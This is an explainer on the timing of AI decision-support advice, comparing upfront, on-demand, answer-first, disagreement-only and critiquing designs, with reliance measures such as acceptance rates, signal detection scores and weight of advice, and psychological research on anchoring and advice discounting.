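# Showing AI advice after a person's first answer: update, disagreement-only and feedback designs

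## What does it mean to show AI advice only after a person has answered?

AI decision support is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor judging whether a scan shows a tumor or a loan officer judging whether an applicant will repay. The software often shows its output while the person is still working out an answer, but it can also show it only after the person has committed to one. Designers who choose the delay want a human judgment that the AI has not yet influenced, and they hope that someone who has already thought about the case will be less likely to be misled when the AI is wrong.

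Showing AI advice only after a person has answered can mean several different arrangements, and researchers in medicine and computer science have given them overlapping names. A single case is enough to show how they differ.

### One X-ray, five designs

A radiologist has to say whether a chest X-ray shows a nodule, a small rounded spot that can be an early cancer. A detection program has marked a spot near the left collarbone on the same image. The spot may be a nodule or a blood vessel crossing a rib.

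With upfront advice, the program's mark is already on the image when the radiologist first examines the lungs. She gives only one answer, so she has no earlier answer to change, and nobody can tell afterwards what she would have said without the program. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) used this arrangement for knee scans, putting the AI's diagnosis on the same questionnaire page where the radiologist entered a diagnosis.

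On-demand advice shows a button in place of the AI's mark. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) labeled theirs "See AI's suggestion" in *To Trust or to Think*. The radiologist may click before looking at the lungs, after five minutes, or never. One who clicks immediately in effect gets upfront advice, while another who clicks late comes close to answering first, except that the software has no record of what she thought before clicking.

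Answer-first advice requires a person to record an answer before seeing the AI's. For example, a radiologist reads the unmarked image and enters "no nodule". The AI's mark then appears, whether or not it agrees with her answer, and she can confirm or change what she entered. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes a test in which physicians drew a box around every suspected nodule on the unmarked X-ray, then checked the software's output before making a final diagnosis. The exchange can have more than two steps. In a second experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, on electrocardiograms, one group of doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, had a chance to revise their own, then saw a written explanation and gave a final answer.

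Disagreement-only advice also starts with a recorded answer. The program then compares that answer with its own output. If both are "no nodule", the radiologist sees no advice and moves on to the next patient. If she entered "no nodule" and the program has marked the collarbone, the mark appears and she can reconsider. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak and Cuocolo, 2026) describes a version for written reports, in which language software compares the radiologist's transcribed text with an image detector's findings and raises an alert only where the two conflict.

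A disagreement-only design requires someone to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. This is simple for a yes-or-no question but much harder when the radiologist has drawn three boxes and the program two. A radiologist who knows the rule can infer from the absence of an alert that the program reached the same answer, so on a yes-or-no question she learns exactly as much as she would under answer-first advice. The two designs differ in how often the software interrupts her and whether she sees an explicit message of agreement.

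The remaining design is AI feedback, in which the program comments on the radiologist's existing answer or draft. The comment need not contain a rival answer. *Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994) describes an early program called ICON that did this for chest X-rays. The radiologist entered the findings and a proposed diagnosis, and ICON produced a discussion of how the findings related to the diagnosis and which further findings might clarify it. After reading such a comment, the radiologist still has to work out whether to change the diagnosis.

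Whether a person can change their first answer after seeing the advice depends on the workflow. A radiologist can revise a draft report until signing it. Gertner, who was building a commenting program for emergency surgery, pointed out that a doctor can rescind an order for a CT scan before it is carried out, so a comment that arrives before the patient reaches the scanner can still affect the treatment.

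AI feedback is different from outcome feedback, which tells the person afterwards what the correct answer was. For the radiologist, that might be a biopsy result weeks later. By then the report has gone out, and the result can only affect how she reads later X-rays or how far she trusts the program next time. The program's comment comes earlier and is another opinion that could be wrong. Kocak and Cuocolo list confusing the two as a risk of AI teaching tools, which may present a wrong answer to a trainee as the truth.

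### Ways of going wrong

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, as when a radiologist accepts the program's mark and reports a nodule, but the spot near the collarbone is a blood vessel. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right, as when she dismisses the mark and the nodule is real. The two need to be counted separately because a design that merely leads people to disregard the program will lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance. Reporting only over-reliance would make that design look like an improvement.

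Buçinca and colleagues sometimes define over-reliance more strictly, counting it only when a person accepts wrong advice and could have chosen better alone. This excludes cases in which the person and the AI independently give the same wrong answer. For example, a radiologist who would have mistaken a vessel for a nodule without the AI has accepted bad advice, but the advice has not made her answer worse.

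One suspected cause of over-reliance is anchoring, in which an opinion or value seen early pulls later judgments toward it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) summarize the usual account that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it with effort, and may stop adjusting too soon. They regard an AI recommendation as such an anchor. If the X-ray already has a mark at the collarbone, the radiologist may look there first and search the rest of the lungs less thoroughly. Her own first answer can also be an anchor. After entering "no nodule", she may keep that answer even when the AI's mark is correct.

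Asking for an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes a person think before accepting advice. The idea comes from research on diagnostic error. Buçinca and colleagues contrast it with teaching doctors about bias in advance, because a forcing step operates at the moment of decision. Examples include a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis and a request to rule out an alternative explicitly. Their own experiment counted three interfaces as cognitive forcing: the on-demand button, the answer-first screen and a 30-second wait behind the message "AI is processing the image". The wait delays the advice without requiring an answer, so a person may or may not spend the 30 seconds studying the picture.

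### Groupthink, in two senses

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to settle on a shared view without testing it properly. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term in the 1970s. Applied to AI advice, the term covers two problems, one larger than the other.

A hospital that adds a detection program to a radiologist's work expects two opinions on each X-ray. If the radiologist starts agreeing with whatever the program marks, the hospital effectively gets only one opinion, and her agreement is no longer evidence that the mark is right.

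When many people adopt the answers of the same program, they all make its mistakes and can't outvote them. Suppose five radiologists each misread one X-ray in five, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be wrong on about 6 percent of X-rays, because three or more rarely misread the same one. If all five instead adopt the answers of one program that also misreads one X-ray in five, the majority will be wrong on 20 percent, even though no individual has become less accurate.

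One of the two problems can occur without the other. A radiologist who defers to a program that is better than she is will make fewer errors, so deferring looks sensible in each case, but a whole department that does the same loses its independent check on the program. Recorded first answers are relevant to both problems because they show how much one person changed her answer after seeing the advice, and they give the department a set of readings that the program did not influence.

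### Where the designs came from

Programs that wait for a doctor's answer are older than machine learning in the clinic. In the early 1980s, Perry Miller built ATTENDING, which took an anesthetist's plan for a patient and wrote a prose critique of it. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) objected that the usual expert system, which works out a solution and presents it, has the effect of "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine". Anesthetists often have several acceptable ways to proceed, and the choice may rest on experience or on details of the patient that are hard to encode.

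ATTENDING stored its knowledge as a hierarchy of decisions and sub-decisions, linked to records of what particular medical problems imply for anesthesia. It followed the proposed plan through that hierarchy, assessed the risks and suggested alternatives. It also confirmed acceptable choices, so in present terms it gave AI feedback whether or not it identified a problem. Gertner reports that the approach arose from worries that a doctor might take a ready-made solution too literally, without evaluating it, or might tire of solutions that seemed wrong and stop using the system. These worries correspond to what researchers now call over-reliance and under-reliance.

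ONCOCIN, a program for planning cancer treatment, began as an ordinary adviser that displayed the treatment its protocols called for. Doctors who tested it disliked having to justify themselves each time they overrode it, so Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe worked on converting it into a critic. The revised program still computed its own plan, but kept it hidden and asked for the doctor's plan first. It then compared the two step by step, listed the significant differences, and let the doctor choose which ones to have explained. This is close to disagreement-only advice, applied to the parts of a plan. The redesign was meant to make the program more acceptable to doctors, and protecting their independent judgment was a side effect.

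Gertner's own system for trauma care commented even less, and only when it detected a significant problem, because a surgeon with a bleeding patient has little attention to spare. Prescribing software still uses this approach. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes programs that criticize a prescription only when it conflicts with current medical guidance, and contrasts them with on-demand systems, which a doctor has to consult.

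Radiology arrived at answer-first advice separately and for a different reason, which was to catch cancers that people overlook. In June 1998 the FDA (1998), the US regulator of medical devices, announced its approval of the M1000 ImageChecker, which scanned mammograms with a laser and highlighted suspicious areas on a monitor. The radiologist first read the films as usual, then switched on the markers and checked the original film again for anything missed. The announcement doesn't mention a step in which the radiologist writes down the first reading, so the order depended on the radiologist's discipline. An experiment can enforce the order by withholding the output until the person has answered.

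Radiologists call software used in this way a "second reader", by analogy with a second doctor who checks the same image. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of detection software, distinguishes this from "concurrent" reading, in which the output is available at any time during interpretation. To test a second reader, radiologists interpret each image without the software's marks and then with them, possibly in one session. To test a concurrent reader, they do the unaided and aided readings in separate sessions, and the agency recommends at least four weeks between sessions that repeat the same cases, so that readers do not answer from memory. Using software as a second reader takes more time because the radiologist reads everything twice, and *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* gives this as a reason for the interest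 in concurrent use.

Around 2019, researchers studying how people work with machine-learning models began to directly compare showing AI advice before and after a person's first answer, often with lay participants and invented tasks. Buçinca and colleagues called their answer-first design "update" because participants could update their initial decision. Swaroop and colleagues, who asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens, called the same design "AI-after" and treated the two labels as equivalent.

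### One design, many names

The table matches the five designs with the labels that these literatures use.

| Design | When the AI's output appears | Can the answer change? | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront advice | From the start | There is no earlier recorded answer | "AI-before" (Swaroop and colleagues), "AI-first" (Cabitza and colleagues), "concurrent" or "simultaneous" (FDA), one-step |
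| On-demand advice | When the person asks for it | Yes, until the person submits | "on demand" (Buçinca and colleagues) |
| Answer-first advice | After a recorded answer, every time | Yes | "update" (Buçinca and colleagues), "AI-after" (Swaroop and colleagues), "human-first" (Cabitza and colleagues), "sequential" or "second reader" (FDA), two-step, AI-second |
| Disagreement-only advice | After a recorded answer, if the two differ | Yes | conditional advice, "second reader and quality assurance" (Kocak and Cuocolo) |
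| AI feedback | After a finished answer or draft | Yes, if there is still time to act | "critiquing" (Gertner) |

"Second reader" appears in two rows because authors use it for both designs. It has another use in breast screening, where Kocak and Cuocolo describe a "supporting reader" workflow. The AI's reading counts as the second one only if it matches the first radiologist's, and any mismatch goes to another radiologist. The first radiologist does not revise their answer, so the AI is not an adviser. The workflow resembles the hybrid confirmation tree, a rule for combining independent answers. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, uses "first reader" for software whose results the radiologist merely checks, which gives the AI a much larger role than just showing its output first.

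Terms for reliance also need care. Cabitza and colleagues use "over-reliance" for any case in which a person drops an initial judgment for the AI's conflicting one, so they call over-reliance beneficial when the AI was right. They use "under-reliance" for cases in which a person abandons their own judgment after the AI has agreed with it. The radiologist who keeps a wrong "no nodule" answer despite a correct AI mark is under-relying in the sense defined earlier, but Cabitza and colleagues call this "detrimental self-reliance".

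## How can one tell whether the advice helped?

When a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about an X-ray before seeing the AI's answer, there are four possible outcomes: both are right, only the radiologist is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. So advice can change the result only when they disagree, assuming the radiologist doesn't abandon an answer that the AI has confirmed.

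Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, make that assumption and arrive at a formula for how often the final answer is right:

final accuracy = P(both right) + P(only the human right) × (1 − F) + P(only the AI right) × H

P is the share of cases in each group. H is the rate at which people accept correct contrary advice, and F is the rate at which they accept wrong contrary advice.

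Say the radiologist alone is right on 70 percent of X-rays, the program is right on 80 percent, and their errors are independent. Let H be 34 percent and F be 20 percent, the average rates Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets.

| First answer and AI's answer | Share of X-rays | Share of these that end up right | Contribution to final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 100% | 56.0 points |
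| Only the human right | 14% | 80% (1 − F) | 11.2 points |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 34% (H) | 8.2 points |
| Both wrong | 6% | 0% | 0 points |

Final accuracy is about 75.4 percent. The advice helped the radiologist, who would have scored 70 percent alone, but the program alone would have scored 80 percent. The pair does worse than its better member, so it shows no complementarity.

She loses most by rejecting good advice. She gets 67.2 points from the first two rows, so to match the program she needs 12.8 of the 24 points in the third row. With F unchanged, she would have to raise H from 34 to about 53 percent. If she always knew which of two conflicting answers was right, she would reach 94 percent. The remaining 6 percent are shared errors, which handling disagreements better cannot fix.

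*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) calls H "relative AI reliance" and 1 − F "relative self-reliance". The switch rate combines H and F, so it rises whether a person accepts more good advice or more bad advice. In the example, the radiologist switches on 11 of every 38 disagreements, or 29 percent.

The broad and strict definitions of over-reliance also give very different figures. The program is wrong on 20 X-rays in 100, and under the broad definition the radiologist over-relies on it whenever she ends up agreeing with it, which happens on 8.8 of the 20, or 44 percent. The strict definition leaves out the 6 X-rays she had already misread herself. She accepts wrong advice on 2.8 of the remaining 14, or 20 percent, which is F. Both definitions are common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed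 22 experiments and found that ten used the broad definition and ten looked at how people resolved disagreements.

### Telling good advice from bad

A low F can mean that someone is good at spotting bad advice, or merely that they rarely take any. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Response bias is a general readiness to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. Berger and colleagues calculate them as follows:

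discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, about 84 percent becomes 1 and about 16 percent becomes −1. Someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often has a d′ of zero. A positive c means the person is reluctant to accept advice, and a negative c means they are eager to. The radiologist in the example has a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so she is weak at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept either.

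The next table keeps her discrimination at 0.43 and changes only her readiness to accept advice.

| Readiness to accept advice | c | H | F | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very reluctant | 1.20 | 16% | 8% | 72.8% |
| As in the example | 0.63 | 34% | 20% | 75.4% |
| Neutral | 0 | 58% | 42% | 78.2% |
| Very eager | −1.20 | 92% | 84% | 80.4% |

A new interface that moved people from the neutral row to the row above it would cut over-reliance from 42 to 20 percent. It would also lower accuracy by almost three points, because people would turn down more of the good advice, and good contrary advice is more common than bad.

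When the human is more accurate than the program, the order reverses and caution helps. If the radiologist is right on 80 percent of X-rays and the program on 70 percent, neutral readiness still gives 78.2 percent, but the very reluctant radiologist scores 80.4. With discrimination this weak, no level of readiness gets the pair more than about half a percentage point above its better member. Larger gains require people to get better at recognizing which advice is wrong.

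The same mechanism worked in the other direction in an experiment on used-car prices. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with upfront AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical specifications, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 66.9 percent with the fuller display, compared with 61.8 percent with the verdict alone. People who saw the fuller display followed correct advice more often (77.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.8), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 percent, compared with 43.8). They were more likely to agree with an AI that was usually right, but there was no sign that they were better at spotting its errors. Mishra and colleagues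 point out that the same shift could lower accuracy if the people were more reliable than the AI.

Scoring an individual participant requires many cases in which the advice disagrees with their first answer. A participant who rejects all five pieces of correct contrary advice they receive has an H of zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds one half to the number accepted and one to the number of opportunities. This participant's H becomes 0.5/6, or about 8 percent, which makes the score calculable, but five cases are still very little evidence about an individual.

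### How well could the person have done?

Perfect discrimination is an unfair standard if nothing on the X-ray reveals which answer is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. This decision-maker picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can be plain accuracy, or it can penalize a missed cancer more than a false alarm.

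The framework's baseline is the score from always using the human's answers or always using the AI's, whichever is better. Its benchmark is the score an ideal decision-maker would get by choosing between them case by case. The difference between the two scores is the most that combining human and AI answers could add.

Guo and colleagues then split a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who must side with the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did, but chooses the best cases for doing so. The reliance loss is how far this constrained decision-maker falls short of the benchmark, and it comes from switching too often or too seldom. The rest of the shortfall, the discrimination loss, comes from the real person switching on the wrong cases.

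For the radiologist, the baseline is 80 percent. The benchmark is 94 percent if the X-rays contain enough information to settle every disagreement. She switches on 11 X-rays in 100. An ideal decision-maker limited to 11 switches would switch only where the program was right, and would score 81 percent. So 13 points of her shortfall come from switching too rarely, and 5.6 come from switching on the wrong X-rays.

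The 94 percent is an upper bound. In most experiments every case is different, so treating each one as fully predictable gives the ideal decision-maker information that is available only in hindsight. Guo and colleagues also compute a lower bound by grouping similar cases and letting the ideal decision-maker learn only what holds for each group.

They define over-reliance as siding with the AI in more disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would, which differs from the definition in the rest of the literature. By their definition, the radiologist under-relies, even though she accepts a fifth of the wrong advice that contradicts her first answer.

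Guo and colleagues applied the framework to published experiments and revised some of the original explanations. In a study of law-school admission questions, the experimenters had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did switch too often, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they had almost nothing to add, and the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) make the same distinction in general terms in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Complementarity can fail because people rely on the AI badly or because the potential for it never existed.

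Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment on the timing of advice, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. One group saw the advice upfront and the other answered first. The original experimenters had found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, the answer-first group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, so answering first brought people closer to the right amount of switching without helping them choose when to switch. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the framework requires each person's own answer before the advice. The upfront group never gave one, so Guo and colleagues had to use a substitute.

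### Estimates on a scale

The framework assumes that people choose between two answers. Someone estimating a number can also settle somewhere in between, and for this researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Pathologists, for example, estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells. If a pathologist first says 20 percent, the AI says 40 and the pathologist settles on 26, the pathologist has moved 6 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they went past it.

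*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research showing that people typically move about 30 percent of the way toward advice. Going halfway would usually be reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. The paper also notes that this fraction is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and that it can take extreme values. Many researchers clip it to the range from 0 to 1, which can distort the average. A regression that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice avoids the division, but it separates their influences poorly when the two are strongly correlated.

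The weight of advice measures how much the advice changed an answer, but not whether the change was an improvement. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumor cells. If the true value is 18 percent, the pathologist who moved from 20 to 26 percent turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the true value is 35 percent, the same move corrected an error, yet the weight of advice is 0.3 in both cases.

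In their own experiment with 28 pathology experts, wrong AI advice overturned a correct earlier answer in about 7 percent of all AI-assisted estimates. This figure has a different denominator from F, so the two can't be compared directly. The radiologist has an F of 20 percent but makes this mistake on only 2.8 percent of all X-rays, because wrong contrary advice is rare.

### Agreement can be coincidence

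With upfront advice there is no first answer, so most of these measures are unavailable. An experimenter can still count how often people agree with the AI, but that count includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it. In the worked example, the radiologist's final answers match the program's on 73 percent of X-rays. She had already given the same answer on 62 percent before seeing the program's output, so only the other 11 percent reflect a change of mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the first answer matches the advice.

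Agreement with the AI is also a poor guide to accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow its advice two-thirds of the time. They are always right if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but right only a third of the time if they override it only when it is right.

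On-demand advice has the same problem. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people whether two photographs showed the same person. When advice was available on demand, people requested it on about a quarter of trials. They agreed with the AI more on those trials than when its advice was visible from the start. Requested advice may be more persuasive, or people may have asked for it mainly when they had no firm view. Without a recorded first answer, one cannot use the agreement rate to distinguish between these explanations.

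One way around the gap is to use two separate sessions, as in the FDA's guidance on concurrent readers. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, doctors diagnosed growths in colonoscopy videos and repeated the task with AI advice at least two weeks later. Some answers may have changed only because doctors do not always give the same diagnosis twice.

A control group that never sees the advice can also stand in for the missing first answers. Suppose 40 percent of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 30 percent of the people who saw its advice do. The advice has reduced disagreement by 10 percentage points out of a possible 40, so Berger and colleagues would put the acceptance rate at 25 percent. They average these rates separately over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, which gives estimates of H and F for the group but not for any individual.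 In research on learning from a teacher, *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* similarly measures a "reveal effect", the change in people's choices caused by showing them the teacher's advice, apart from what they learn through their own experience.

### Testing the timing itself

Many experiments avoid the problem by having everyone answer first. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction about a person from a profile, saw the advice of one or more AIs, and then made a final prediction. This design yields a full set of reliance measures and can show whether the number of advisers matters. Testing whether answering first matters would require a comparison group that saw the advice without answering first, which the experiment did not have.

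Most studies that measure reliance carefully have this limitation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used an answer-first procedure and only four used upfront advice, so at most four could have compared the two. The review included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures need a first answer, which probably contributed to the imbalance.

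A test of timing needs an upfront group and an answer-first group, preferably with a third group that gets no advice. Final accuracy can be measured in all three, separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. For the radiologist, advice raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent on X-rays where the program is right and lowers it from 70 to 56 percent where the program is wrong. Final accuracy on both kinds of X-ray can also be measured in an upfront group, without guessing what its first answers would have been. H and F from the answer-first group cannot be assumed to hold for the upfront group, because committing to an answer may change how people treat the advice.

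## Why might the order of answer and advice matter?

People can anchor on whichever comes first, the advice or their own answer. Answering first should therefore reduce the influence of the advice, but it may also make people stick to their own answer. Psychologists have studied both effects with human advisers, mostly by asking students to estimate dates, ages or calories.

### Seeing the advice first

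Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, attribute part of the anchoring effect to people's reluctance to make adjustments that look extreme. In seven studies with 5,279 people, they varied cues about what counted as extreme that were irrelevant to the right answer, such as the largest adjustment people could make. People were less likely to adjust past a given point when it was close to that maximum. For example, a change of 10 points looks more extreme when the maximum is 12 than when it is 40.

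Early advice may also narrow the search for evidence. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes people's tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favor a hypothesis they already have. An AI mark at the collarbone gives the radiologist such a hypothesis. Her own answer of "no nodule" does too, and could lead her to look for signs that the spot is a blood vessel.

Advice contains information, so moving toward it is not in itself a bias. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, tried to separate deliberate use of advice from an influence that people don't notice. They asked Canadian students to date 100 historical events, such as the fall of the Roman Empire, and showed them another student's estimates. Some students saw each estimate before giving their own, and others answered first.

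In the last of three experiments, 88 students gave two dates for each event, first an independent guess and then an estimate that could take advice into account. Students who had already seen the advice had to enter the guess they would have made without it, but they could not do this. Their "independent" guesses were a median of 20 years from the advice, compared with 55 years for students who had not seen it. The two groups then gave the advice similar weight when they revised, so those who saw it early did not deliberately trust it more. Their final estimates were still closer to it (a median of 12 years away, compared with 21) because their first guesses had already shifted.

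Students who saw the advice first also had more confidence in it. All the students judged how likely the true date was to fall in an interval around the adviser's estimate, for example 1910 to 1930 for an estimate of 1920. The average answer was 54.4 percent among students who saw the advice first and 48.8 percent among those who answered first. The interval contained the true date for only 15 of the 100 events. Koehler and Beauregard call the effect of seeing the advice first an illusion of confirmation. The students apparently took the closeness of their guesses to the estimate as support for the advice, even though the advice had helped to produce those guesses. In an earlier experiment with 151 students, some had to rate how much the advice had influenced them before they judged its accuracy. The illusion persisted even though their most common rating was the maximum.

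Koehler and Beauregard also describe an experiment by Sniezek and Buckley (1995) that used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People who saw two advisers' answers before giving their own were more overconfident than people who answered first. This result is harder to interpret because participants were judging their own final answers, which may have differed in accuracy between the groups.

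If AI advice works the same way, a hospital that wants a radiologist's independent reading has to collect it before she sees the AI's mark, because telling her to ignore the mark afterward won't work. Early advice wouldn't necessarily make the final answer worse, though. Koehler and Beauregard suggest that it might even help, because people usually give too little weight to others' opinions.

Advisers can be anchored too, if they hear the person's own answer first. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) argues that people who have thought a problem through are more likely to mention their own view when they ask for advice. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that when they do, averaging the two opinions helps less, because the opinions share sources of error. A detection program that never receives the radiologist's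 answer can't be anchored by it.

### Moving away from the advice

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found across five studies that people who saw advice first were less likely to end up close to it than people who had answered first. Simple anchoring does not predict this result.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of these studies, in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and earned a bonus for coming within three years. Half received advice before they saw the photograph. The others guessed first and could then revise. The researchers presented the median guess of a separate group as another participant's answer. People who saw this advice first started from it and adjusted slightly up or down. They also had less confidence in the advice than people who guessed first. In another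 of the five studies, people who saw advice first looked for more cues, so early advice does not always narrow the search for evidence.

People who guessed first tended to follow the advice when it nearly matched their guess and ignore it when it was far away. This may explain why early advice lowered confidence here but raised it in Koehler and Beauregard's experiments. The students in those experiments knew little about most of the dates, and guesses made without advice were typically about 50 years away from it, so answering first seldom produced a reassuring match. By contrast, a median guess at someone's age is probably close to what many people would say after looking at the photograph.

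Rader and colleagues tested the accuracy of 1,232 people and included some very bad advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. The bad advice strongly affected people who saw it before answering. These people also benefited less from good advice, because they moved their answers away from it. People who answered first were more accurate overall, and both groups did better than people who received no advice.

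This is good evidence for answering first, but part of the advantage may be limited to estimates on a scale. Someone who thinks a suggested age of 40 is slightly too low can say 43, but a radiologist deciding whether there is a nodule can only agree or disagree with the program.

### Sticking with a first answer

A person who has already answered tends to give advice too little weight. In Yaniv (2004), *Receiving Other People's Advice*, 30 students dated 15 historical events, then saw another student's estimate for each and could revise their own. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, while the best weights, which Yaniv calculated from the true dates, averaged 0.44. The more knowledgeable half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others. In a second experiment with 48 students, the more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.17 to advice far from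 their first estimate and 0.33 to advice close to it.

Discounting would do little harm if it applied mainly to bad advice. Yaniv tested this with 76 students, creating the advice by adding years to their first estimates or subtracting years from them, so that half of it pointed toward the truth and half away from it. When the advice was at least 70 years from the first estimate, the more knowledgeable students gave it a weight of 0.27 if it pointed the right way and 0.18 if it pointed the wrong way. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they discounted both.

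Yaniv's students lost surprisingly little accuracy by discounting advice. In the first experiment, advice reduced their average error from 56 to 45 years. Adding 0.17 to every weight they gave the advice would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a small move toward another estimate averages out some error. A yes-or-no question does not allow a small move, so a radiologist who rejects a correct mark gains nothing from it.

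One explanation for why people discount advice is commitment, the wish to stay consistent with an answer they have already given. Yaniv doubts that commitment explains these results, because the students answered privately, had a financial reason to be accurate and did not have to justify themselves. It also does not readily explain why less knowledgeable students took more advice. Yaniv prefers the simpler explanation that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) gives the same explanation for the discounting it reports. Commitment could still matter more in a hospital, because a radiologist who enters a reading under her own name has more reason to be consistent than an anonymous student.

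In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) examined what happens when people can't form their own opinion. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group knew the food, gave a first estimate and then saw five estimates by other people. The other group saw six estimates but only a letter in place of the food's name. The students who knew the food kept their first estimate 52.5 percent of the time, and their final estimates were off by 76 calories on average, compared with 66 for the students who didn't know the food. Averaging all six estimates would have given an error of about 55 calories.

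A second experiment, with 89 students, left out the first estimates. Everyone saw six estimates by other people, and the groups differed only in whether they knew the food. The average error was again 76 calories for students who knew the food and 66 for those who didn't. Recording an answer therefore seems to have added little to the problem, because students who knew the food did just as badly without recording one. Even when AI advice comes first, the radiologist can see the X-ray as well as the program's mark, so she may form her own view and discount the program.

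In a third experiment, with 92 students, one group estimated a food's calories from five other people's answers before learning what the food was, and could then revise the estimate. Their final error was 66 calories, compared with 78 for students who knew the food from the start, so forming their own opinion late made them more accurate. Neither group answered before seeing the advice, which means this does not contradict Rader and colleagues, but it does show that an early opinion can reduce accuracy when the advice is good. The average of the five estimates was off by about 57 calories, while students' unaided estimates in the first experiment were off by 91. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that favoring one's own opinion can be justified when one knows more than the advisers.

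### Confidence and the effort of reopening a case

Knowing the food made students more confident as well as less accurate. In the first calorie experiment, students who knew the food had an average confidence of 56 percent, compared with 47 percent for those who saw only a letter. In the third, learning the food's name raised confidence from 44 to 60 percent without improving accuracy.

Confidence in a first answer makes people less willing to revise it. *Decision-making for a social world* describes an experiment in which people made numerical judgments alone or in pairs, then saw the judgments of another person or pair. Members of pairs gave the outside judgments less weight and so benefited less from them. Their greater confidence in their own estimates fully accounted for the difference in weight. A radiologist who has studied an X-ray and found reasons for "no nodule" may likewise be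 more confident than her accuracy warrants.

Revising also takes effort. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compares reopening a completed analysis to returning to a task after an interruption. The radiologist has to remember what she saw at the collarbone and why she dismissed it before she can weigh the new evidence, while keeping her answer takes almost no work. With upfront advice, she can consider the spot and the mark in a single examination.

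Fogliato and colleagues list other obstacles that psychological research has identified. People are reluctant to abandon something they have invested in, and they find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable. They also tend to feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

### Predictions for AI advice

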